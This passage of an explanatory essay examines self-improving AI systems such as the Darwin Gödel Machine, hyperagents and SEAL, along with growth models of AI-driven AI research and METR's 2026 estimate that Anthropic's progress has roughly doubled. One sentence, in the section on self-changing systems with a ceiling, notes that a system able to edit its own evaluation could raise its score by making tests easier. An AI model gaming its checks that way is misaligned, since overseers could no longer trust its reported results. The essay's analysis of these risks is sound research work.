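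### Successors in 2026

Later systems mostly try to choose better edits. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares evidence across several tasks and family lines before an agent changes its code, whereas the DGM relies on a single failed task. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a problem. Scores have also risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* cites a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues that solves 78.3% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. But that system uses a newer language model, so we can't tell from its score how much of the progress came from better self-modification.

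*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses question 5. In the DGM, people wrote the procedure for choosing what to improve, but a hyperagent can edit that procedure too. In a run on reviewing research papers and designing rewards for simulated robots, hyperagents developed their own performance records and long-term notes. One note recorded that an overcorrection had cut reviewing accuracy from 61% to 52%, and another set out how to fix it.

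To measure skill at improving, the team gives an editor a starting agent and 50 attempts to produce a better one, while the editor itself stays frozen. The best new agent's gain over the starting agent is called imp@50. On an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, the original editor had an imp@50 of 0. Editors that had evolved on papers and robots scored 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect grading. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored zero for failing to give its answer in the required format. But the original editor didn't get past that problem in 50 attempts, so the result is still good evidence that skill at improving carried over.

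However, the gains did not keep compounding. When the editors could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, the evolved ones reached 0.64, hardly more than the frozen ones had reached in 50. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.61, and the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier experience gave the evolved editors a head start but little or no improvement in their final score. The paper says that its results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

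### SEAL and other models that change their own weights

The DGM and hyperagents do not change the language model. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method developed at MIT that lets a model influence its own weights. After reading a passage, the model writes a "self-edit", for instance a list of things that follow from the passage. An ordinary training program then adjusts the weights to fit that text, which teaches the model facts from the passage. An outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. It tries several per passage, and the researchers train it to write more like the one that led to the best answers after the weights were adjusted.

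The main experiment used a model with seven billion weights and tested it on passages it could no longer see:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
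| The passage and its own notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After two rounds of the outer loop, SEAL's notes worked better than those by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, but further rounds brought diminishing returns. When Zweiger and colleagues fed SEAL one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse.

In a second experiment, a small model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% without the outer loop to 72.5% with it. The higher rate represents 29 successes in 40 attempts on only eight puzzles, and the team had selected puzzles that a good human-chosen training recipe could solve.

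SEAL's changes survive a reset, and once trained it can take in a new passage without human help. But to learn to write better self-edits, it needs people to supply questions and answers about each training passage. It also can't change the method that turns its self-edits into new weights. A follow-up paper, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), keeps that restriction.

In November 2026, Fan and colleagues removed the training step. They gave an open 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, its marked answers to practice math problems, and a way to try out changes. In its best session, the model raised one setting throughout its network by 0.5, and its accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. The researchers fixed the paired test in advance and allowed the same number of tokens per answer, so luck and extra computing are unlikely to explain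 the gain.

The gain was fairly narrow, though. The original model often reached a solution and then repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and the edited one did this less. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions. The paper describes accuracy as only rising from session to session, but each session began with the original weights and a new edit replaced the old one, so the sequence doesn't show one improvement building on another. Smaller models in the same family did worse, and one with nine billion weights submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero.

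### The systems compared

| System | What changes | Who changes it | Survives a reset? | Better on unseen tasks without outside human work? | Does one gain ease the next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | At most a stored number | User | Sometimes | No | No |
| Spam filter that engineers retrain | Weights, between versions | Engineers, with users' reports | Yes | No | No |
| Language model with frozen weights | Current session | Model and user | No | No | No |
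| Agent that keeps notes | Stored memory | Agent | Yes | If the notes are general enough | Possibly, while new notes help |
| AlphaZero in training | Weights | Its training program | Yes | Yes | Yes at first, then the rating flattens |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's code and tools | Agent, with suggestions from o1 | Yes | Yes, on coding tests | Somewhat, over 80 cycles |
| SEAL | Weights | Model writes the notes; a fixed program trains on them | Yes, with gradual forgetting | Yes for new passages; the outer loop needs human questions | For about two rounds |

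### Fixed programs with wide reach

Whether a system is fixed or changes itself is a poor guide to how much it can do. In 1936, Turing described a universal machine whose rules never change but which can carry out any computation that any other Turing machine can, given the right instructions on its tape. A laptop's processor works on the same principle. Its circuits are as fixed as a calculator's, but it can run both a chess program and a weather model.

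A self-rewriting program can run on a fixed one. The DGM is written in Python, and the interpreter that executes its code stays the same however often the agents rewrite themselves. Zhang and her co-authors point out that Python can express any computable process, so the DGM could in principle build any computable machine, but so could a programmer with the same interpreter. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* similarly argues that proving a Gödel machine's rewrite is an improvement doesn't prove that the machine can now solve problems beyond the reach of its resources. Self-modification offers a way to find good programs without a person having to write them.

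Frozen models can gain a lot from more thinking time. When Fan and colleagues limited their unedited model to 4,096 tokens per answer, it ran out of room on 80.5% of practice problems. It solved 96% of the rest, or about 19% of all the problems. With the same weights and 16,384 tokens, it solved 57% of similar problems. That increase is almost six times the gain from the model's best edit to itself. AlphaZero's trained network also played better with more time per move. But more thinking time can't supply a fact that isn't in the weights or the prompt and can't be worked out from them.

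### Self-changing systems with a ceiling

A system that changes itself can run into a limit in its task, its feedback or the parts it can't alter. AlphaZero's limit in chess comes from the task.

Feedback also limits how far a system can improve. Hyperagents learned to review papers by predicting whether real conferences had accepted them, and their score rose from 0 to 0.71. A perfect score would mean reproducing the conferences' decisions, including their mistakes, so an agent with better judgment than the reviewers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Systems that learn from their own output can also get worse. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) cites studies in which successive models trained on generated text lost quality or variety, though mixing in real data slowed or prevented this. AlphaZero also learns from material it generates, but its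 feedback is reliable because the rules of chess determine the result of every game.

The DGM's experiments show how much the parts a system can't change can matter. On Polyglot, its agents used OpenAI's small model o3-mini, and 80 cycles of self-modification raised their score on the full test from 14.2% to 30.7%. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a change the agents couldn't make themselves, raised the unmodified starting agent's score to 32.0%, slightly more than self-modification had achieved. The evolved agent scored only 33.3% with the same Claude model, so most of its improvements on this test were specific to o3-mini. The improvements carried over much better on SWE-bench, where the starting agent scored 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the evolved agent scored 59.5%.

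Letting a system change more of itself would remove some of these limits. The DGM's designers suggest that a later version might retrain its own language model, and *Hyperagents* reports early experiments in which the system also changes how it selects parents. Letting a system change its own evaluation is riskiest, because it could then raise its score by making the tests easier.

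## Whether AI that helps build AI removes the ceiling

An AI company that uses its models to build better models is a self-changing system if we count the whole company, including its staff, chips, code and models, as the system. Each model it releases can still be a fixed tool. The fourth premise of the no-ceiling argument, that AI improves itself, is therefore true of the company as a whole. But it was also true of older technologies. Programmers have long used old compilers to build new ones, and engineers use computers to design faster computers. The effect of such a loop depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how much harder the next one is to find.

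### A growth equation for the loop

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning roughly how much a given amount of computing power can do, and let R be research effort. A simple model from the economics of growth gives the proportional growth rate of A as

(1/A) · dA/dt = R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves. If AI does the research, R rises in proportion to A, and with λ = 1 the right side becomes A^(1 − β).

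At β = 0.5, the growth rate rises with the square root of A, so each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. At β = 1.5, the growth rate falls as A rises, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. The table shows the total time in months if the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings of A | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 29 |
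| 5 | 34 | 60 | 135 |
| 10 | 39.7 | 120 | 898 |
| 20 | 40.9 | 240 | about 29,600 |

Returns to research are the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. With λ = 1 they equal 1/β, so the three columns have returns of 2, 1 and 2/3. The loop speeds up if returns are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1.

In the β = 0.5 column, infinitely many doublings fit within 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, at which point A is infinite. Real software can't be infinitely good, so the equation must fail before then. It requires the ninth doubling to take less than a month and the nineteenth less than a day, but training a model takes time. If every doubling takes at least a month, growth from the ninth doubling on can be no faster than exponential.

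The equation also can't show that there is no ceiling, because it puts no upper limit on A. Even in the β = 1.5 column, where the loop keeps getting weaker, A grows forever, roughly as the square of time.

### The same loop with a cap

We can add a ceiling K by multiplying the growth rate by (1 − A/K), as in the logistic equation. Suppose K is 1,000 times the starting level.

| Level reached | β = 0.5 | β = 1.5 |
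|---|---|---|
| 10 times the start | 28 months | 5 years |
| Half the ceiling | 40 months | 65 years |
| 90% of the ceiling | 42 months | 136 years |

Both loops end at the same level, but the stronger one reaches 90% of it about 39 times as fast. Nobody could detect the ceiling from the early data, because after five doublings it has delayed the stronger loop by only about six days. The doubling time keeps getting shorter until A reaches a third of the ceiling, about ten weeks before it reaches 90%. So progress can still be accelerating when the ceiling is less than two doublings away.

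### Ceilings that a loop can remove

A loop can remove a ceiling if the ceiling comes from a shortage of human labour. In the simple model of DEC's expert system XCON, upkeep limited a staff who could write 3,100 rules a year to a program of 6,200. Suppose the program could also write some rules itself, in proportion to its size S:

dS/dt = H + aS − cS

The ceiling is now H/(c − a), where H is the number of rules people write each year, c is the fraction of rules that needs rewriting, and a is the number the program writes per existing rule. With c at 0.5, the ceiling rises from 6,200 rules to 12,400 if a is 0.25, and to 31,000 if a is 0.4. Once a reaches 0.5, the program can do all its own upkeep and this ceiling disappears.

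AI research may work in a similar way. Partial automation would raise the limit set by human labour, and full automation would remove it. Progress would then continue until it reached the next-lowest limit, such as power, chips or data. AI could raise some of those limits too, by designing more efficient chips or finding a training method that needs less text. But it couldn't change the laws of physics, or find a comparison-based sorting method that needs fewer comparisons than the proven minimum.

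### Forethought's estimate of returns to research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) try to estimate whether returns are above 1. They imagine AI systems that can replace any remote worker in AI research, and ask whether software would then improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

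Eth and Davidson compare the growth of software quality with the growth of the research effort behind it. In one estimate they use, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This leaves out improvements made after pretraining. In another, the amount of text a model of given quality can process per dollar doubled about every 3.6 months, but this includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settle on a doubling time of about six months for software efficiency. Measuring effort by the number of human researchers, they find that software quality has probably grown faster than effort, which would put returns above 1.

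With software doubling every six months, returns are above 1 as long as research effort grows less than fourfold a year. If the number of researchers doubled every year, returns would be 2, as in the first column of the growth table.

But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and the number of chips available for experiments has grown too. Suppose the number of researchers doubled every year, experiment compute quadrupled, and both mattered equally. Effort would have grown by a factor of √(2 × 4), or about 2.8, each year, and returns would be only 1.33. If the number of chips then stayed fixed, AI could supply more researchers but no more chips, so effort would rise only with the square root of A.

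| Assumption | Returns | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Only researchers count as effort | 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last |
| Experiments count equally, on fixed chips | 1.33 | 1.19 times as long |
| The same, but experiments get cheaper as fast as software improves | 1.33 | 0.84 times as long |

Eth and Davidson's reply to the objection, which resembles the last row, is that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed number of chips could run more of them. That works if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but less well if an idea that helps a small model has to be tried again at full size. This is hard to settle from the historical record because researchers and computing power grew together. Eth and Davidson's estimate makes an accelerating loop plausible, but a reasonable change in what counts as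 effort could reverse the result.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence from a real company comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

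The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied a wide range of internal data. The blogger thezvi's list of this data, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, training compute, the efficiency of algorithms, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic refused a few requests. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

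METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is now twice as fast, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In October, most of the help still came from AI assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training,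 though researchers saw "signs of life".

The team saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. At most, the finding supports the claim that no ceiling is in sight for those 12 months.

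Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the full report of about 100 pages that METR gave it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the redactions. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much."

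Anthropic's redactions weaken the public case considerably, especially for the 80%, because they include the reasons behind that number. Still, METR doesn't seem to have set out to find this result. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, includes METR's remark that a clear acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence on growing compute. The team still disagreed after seeing the evidence, although most members came to accept the twofold estimate.

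### How the estimate depends on the models

The 1.9 changes a good deal with the data that go into it:

| Models or method | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| Without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's full range of analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| A jump at Claude Mythos Preview, then a new slope | 1.63 |
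| The same, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |

The 1.7 figure comes from Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR says its own estimate is higher because it added newer, unreleased models, Infobae reports. The newest of these finished training only in September and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders can't test the unreleased models, so the trend depends partly on the data points with the least outside scrutiny.

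METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers. The scores of Anthropic's early models may have been too low, which would make the later improvement look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, 1.4 may be the more accurate figure.

The last two rows of the table are from *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), where dprkay redrew METR's chart on the forum LessWrong with the help of an AI model. Mythos Preview, which started a new and stronger family of models, scored so well that a single jump might explain much of the acceleration. A jump followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before fits quite well, but a jump alone doesn't, because scores also rose faster afterwards. In that case, part of the 1.9 is a gain that Anthropic made once. The refit is informal and uses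 few points, so it shows only that this reading is possible.

Bot Mutiny also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Saturation normally makes progress look slower, so it can't easily explain an acceleration, but it makes the newest scores less reliable. METR is uncertain how far a doubled pace on easily checked tasks carries over to broader work.

### Cotra's tenfold speed-up

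Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in total. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, so software progress has to triple. If software used to contribute two thirds of the total, it has to grow only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for further uncertainty and uses a range of 2 to 3.
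2. Better software takes both researchers and experiments. If they matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of each. To go two to three times as fast with the same experiments, a company needs the square of that in labour, or four to nine times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Labour therefore has to keep growing faster to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the speed-up that Anthropic needs today at about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain.

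A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, as if AI let them think, read and type ten times as fast. This would increase output more than giving each researcher nine extra colleagues, because a larger team would lose some of its productivity to coordination.

The derivation shows how demanding a twofold speed-up of the whole process is, but the tenfold figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If the overall pace rose 1.4 times instead of twice, software progress would have to rise 1.8 times in the equal-shares example, and labour only about 3.2 times. The square in the second step is also an assumption. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 and experiments 0.3, a threefold rise in software progress would take about 5 times the labour, or about 39 times with the exponents reversed.

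Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's staff report a similar number. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its framing, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Measures of output can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

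Other experts had expected far less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used a strict definition of a fourfold speed-up, under which the company would be just as happy if it lost all AI help but its employees could do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as in coding. The post called it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who later helped Cotra with her modelling, had expected AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi.

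Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's result shows that the pace rose, but not that it will keep rising.

Some decisions can be made before we know whether AI that helps build AI removes the ceiling. Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress once the pace is twice the fastest earlier sustained rate and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already reached that point, while the company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently" do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

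### How strong the loop would have to be

Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps improve itself, but doubts that this feedback loop can sustain itself. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away.

This estimate could mean that each gain produces a further gain only 10–20% as large, when the loop would need one just as large to sustain itself. A first improvement of 10 points would then grow to a total of between 11.1 and 12.5. The loop would be useful, but nearly all of the progress would still come from people and growing resources.

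Naam wrote this in September and argued in the same piece that progress showed no signs of running away. METR's assessment now counts against the view that nothing has sped up, at least inside Anthropic. It doesn't refute his estimate of the loop's strength, because a new tool can produce a large gain even if the loop is weak. In November, Naam cited data from OpenAI and Google showing that task horizons have grown much more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. These data don't come from Anthropic, so they can't show that METR is wrong about it.

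### Tasks that people still do

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, objects that delegating tasks is not the same as automating the process. A researcher may delegate coding, data cleaning and the first draft of an analysis to AI but still choose the question, notice that a result looks wrong and decide what to try next, and those remaining steps limit the whole process.

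Amdahl's law, which also applies to slow experiments, gives the size of the effect. If AI did 80% of a researcher's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the researcher would be five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires at most 10% of the work to remain at the old speed. AI does poorly on tasks that need judgment, such as METR's test of designing useful evaluations, so it is hard to see how so little work could remain.

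A good counterargument is that AI also changes which work is worth doing. If AI can write code with almost no human effort, a researcher can try 20 versions of an idea instead of choosing two by judgment, so extra labour can partly replace good taste. But each version needs computing power to test, so experiments become the limit instead of people. AI may also take over the remaining steps. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly reach near-full automation by the end of that year. This assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first, which Narayanan's objection puts in doubt.

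### Rising inputs that look like a loop

Progress can also speed up because a company puts more into it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano raise this point, and Naam likewise argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company can also hire more people, run more experiments, or spend more on AI agents that assist its researchers. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as a factor, and one of them considered it the biggest, according to dprkay.

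Spending on agents is the hardest input to separate from self-improvement. dprkay reads a chart published by OpenAI as showing that daily spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500. Four more doublings would bring it to $120,000 a day. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of the list price, spending can't keep doubling every five weeks for long. The speed-up will fade once budgets stop growing if researchers are mainly buying more agent time, but the self-improvement loop is getting stronger if better models make each dollar of that time more productive.

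### What would separate a compounding loop from a one-time gain

The growth equation predicts that a one-time gain in research productivity speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose human research effort doubles every year, and AI then permanently makes every researcher twice as productive. Software progress immediately becomes twice as fast, but the faster pace uses up ideas sooner, so it falls to 1.33 times the old rate after a year and 1.14 times after two. AI's help has to keep growing to hold progress at twice the old rate, and it has to grow even faster for the pace to keep rising.

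Judging by dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's index used to rise by about 15 points a year and now rises by almost 30. If we treat the whole index as software progress, three possible futures look like this:

| What happens next | Points added after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| One-time gain in productivity | 24 | 42 |
| AI's help grows just enough to hold the pace | 30 | 60 |
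| Compounding loop, with the pace doubling every year | 43 | 130 |

METR's interval for the past year, 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, corresponds to about 23 to 42 points. The possible results for next year, 24, 30 and 43 points, would nearly fit in a range that wide, so another year of the same data might not settle the question. A second year probably would, if developers can find tests hard enough to measure the improvement. In the title of METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues warn that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

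Other observations could give an answer sooner:

1. Give comparable research teams different assistants, some this year's best model and some last year's, with the same computing budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers made a similar comparison when they let the starting agent do all the editing. If teams with the newer model find clearly better improvements, and the gap widens with each generation, the loop is compounding. If the older assistant does nearly as well, the main gain came from having an assistant at all.
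2. Measure progress per unit of input. A compounding loop should keep producing faster gains even when staff, experiment compute and spending on agents hold steady. If the pace drops as soon as one of them stops growing, that input was driving it.
3. Check the timing. Better models can speed up research only after researchers have had them for a while, and dprkay guesses that improvements in pretraining take three to six months to show. Acceleration that begins before a strong model is in use must have another cause, as METR suspects for part of late 2025.
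4. Track what AI contributes without help. A loop that no longer depends on people needs AI to choose research questions and recognise good results. The number of important training improvements that AI found, tested and delivered alone would be better evidence than lines of code or staff polls.
5. Compare developers. If AI assistance is the cause, other companies with similar models and budgets should speed up too. If only Anthropic does, a better method or a new family of models becomes a more likely explanation.
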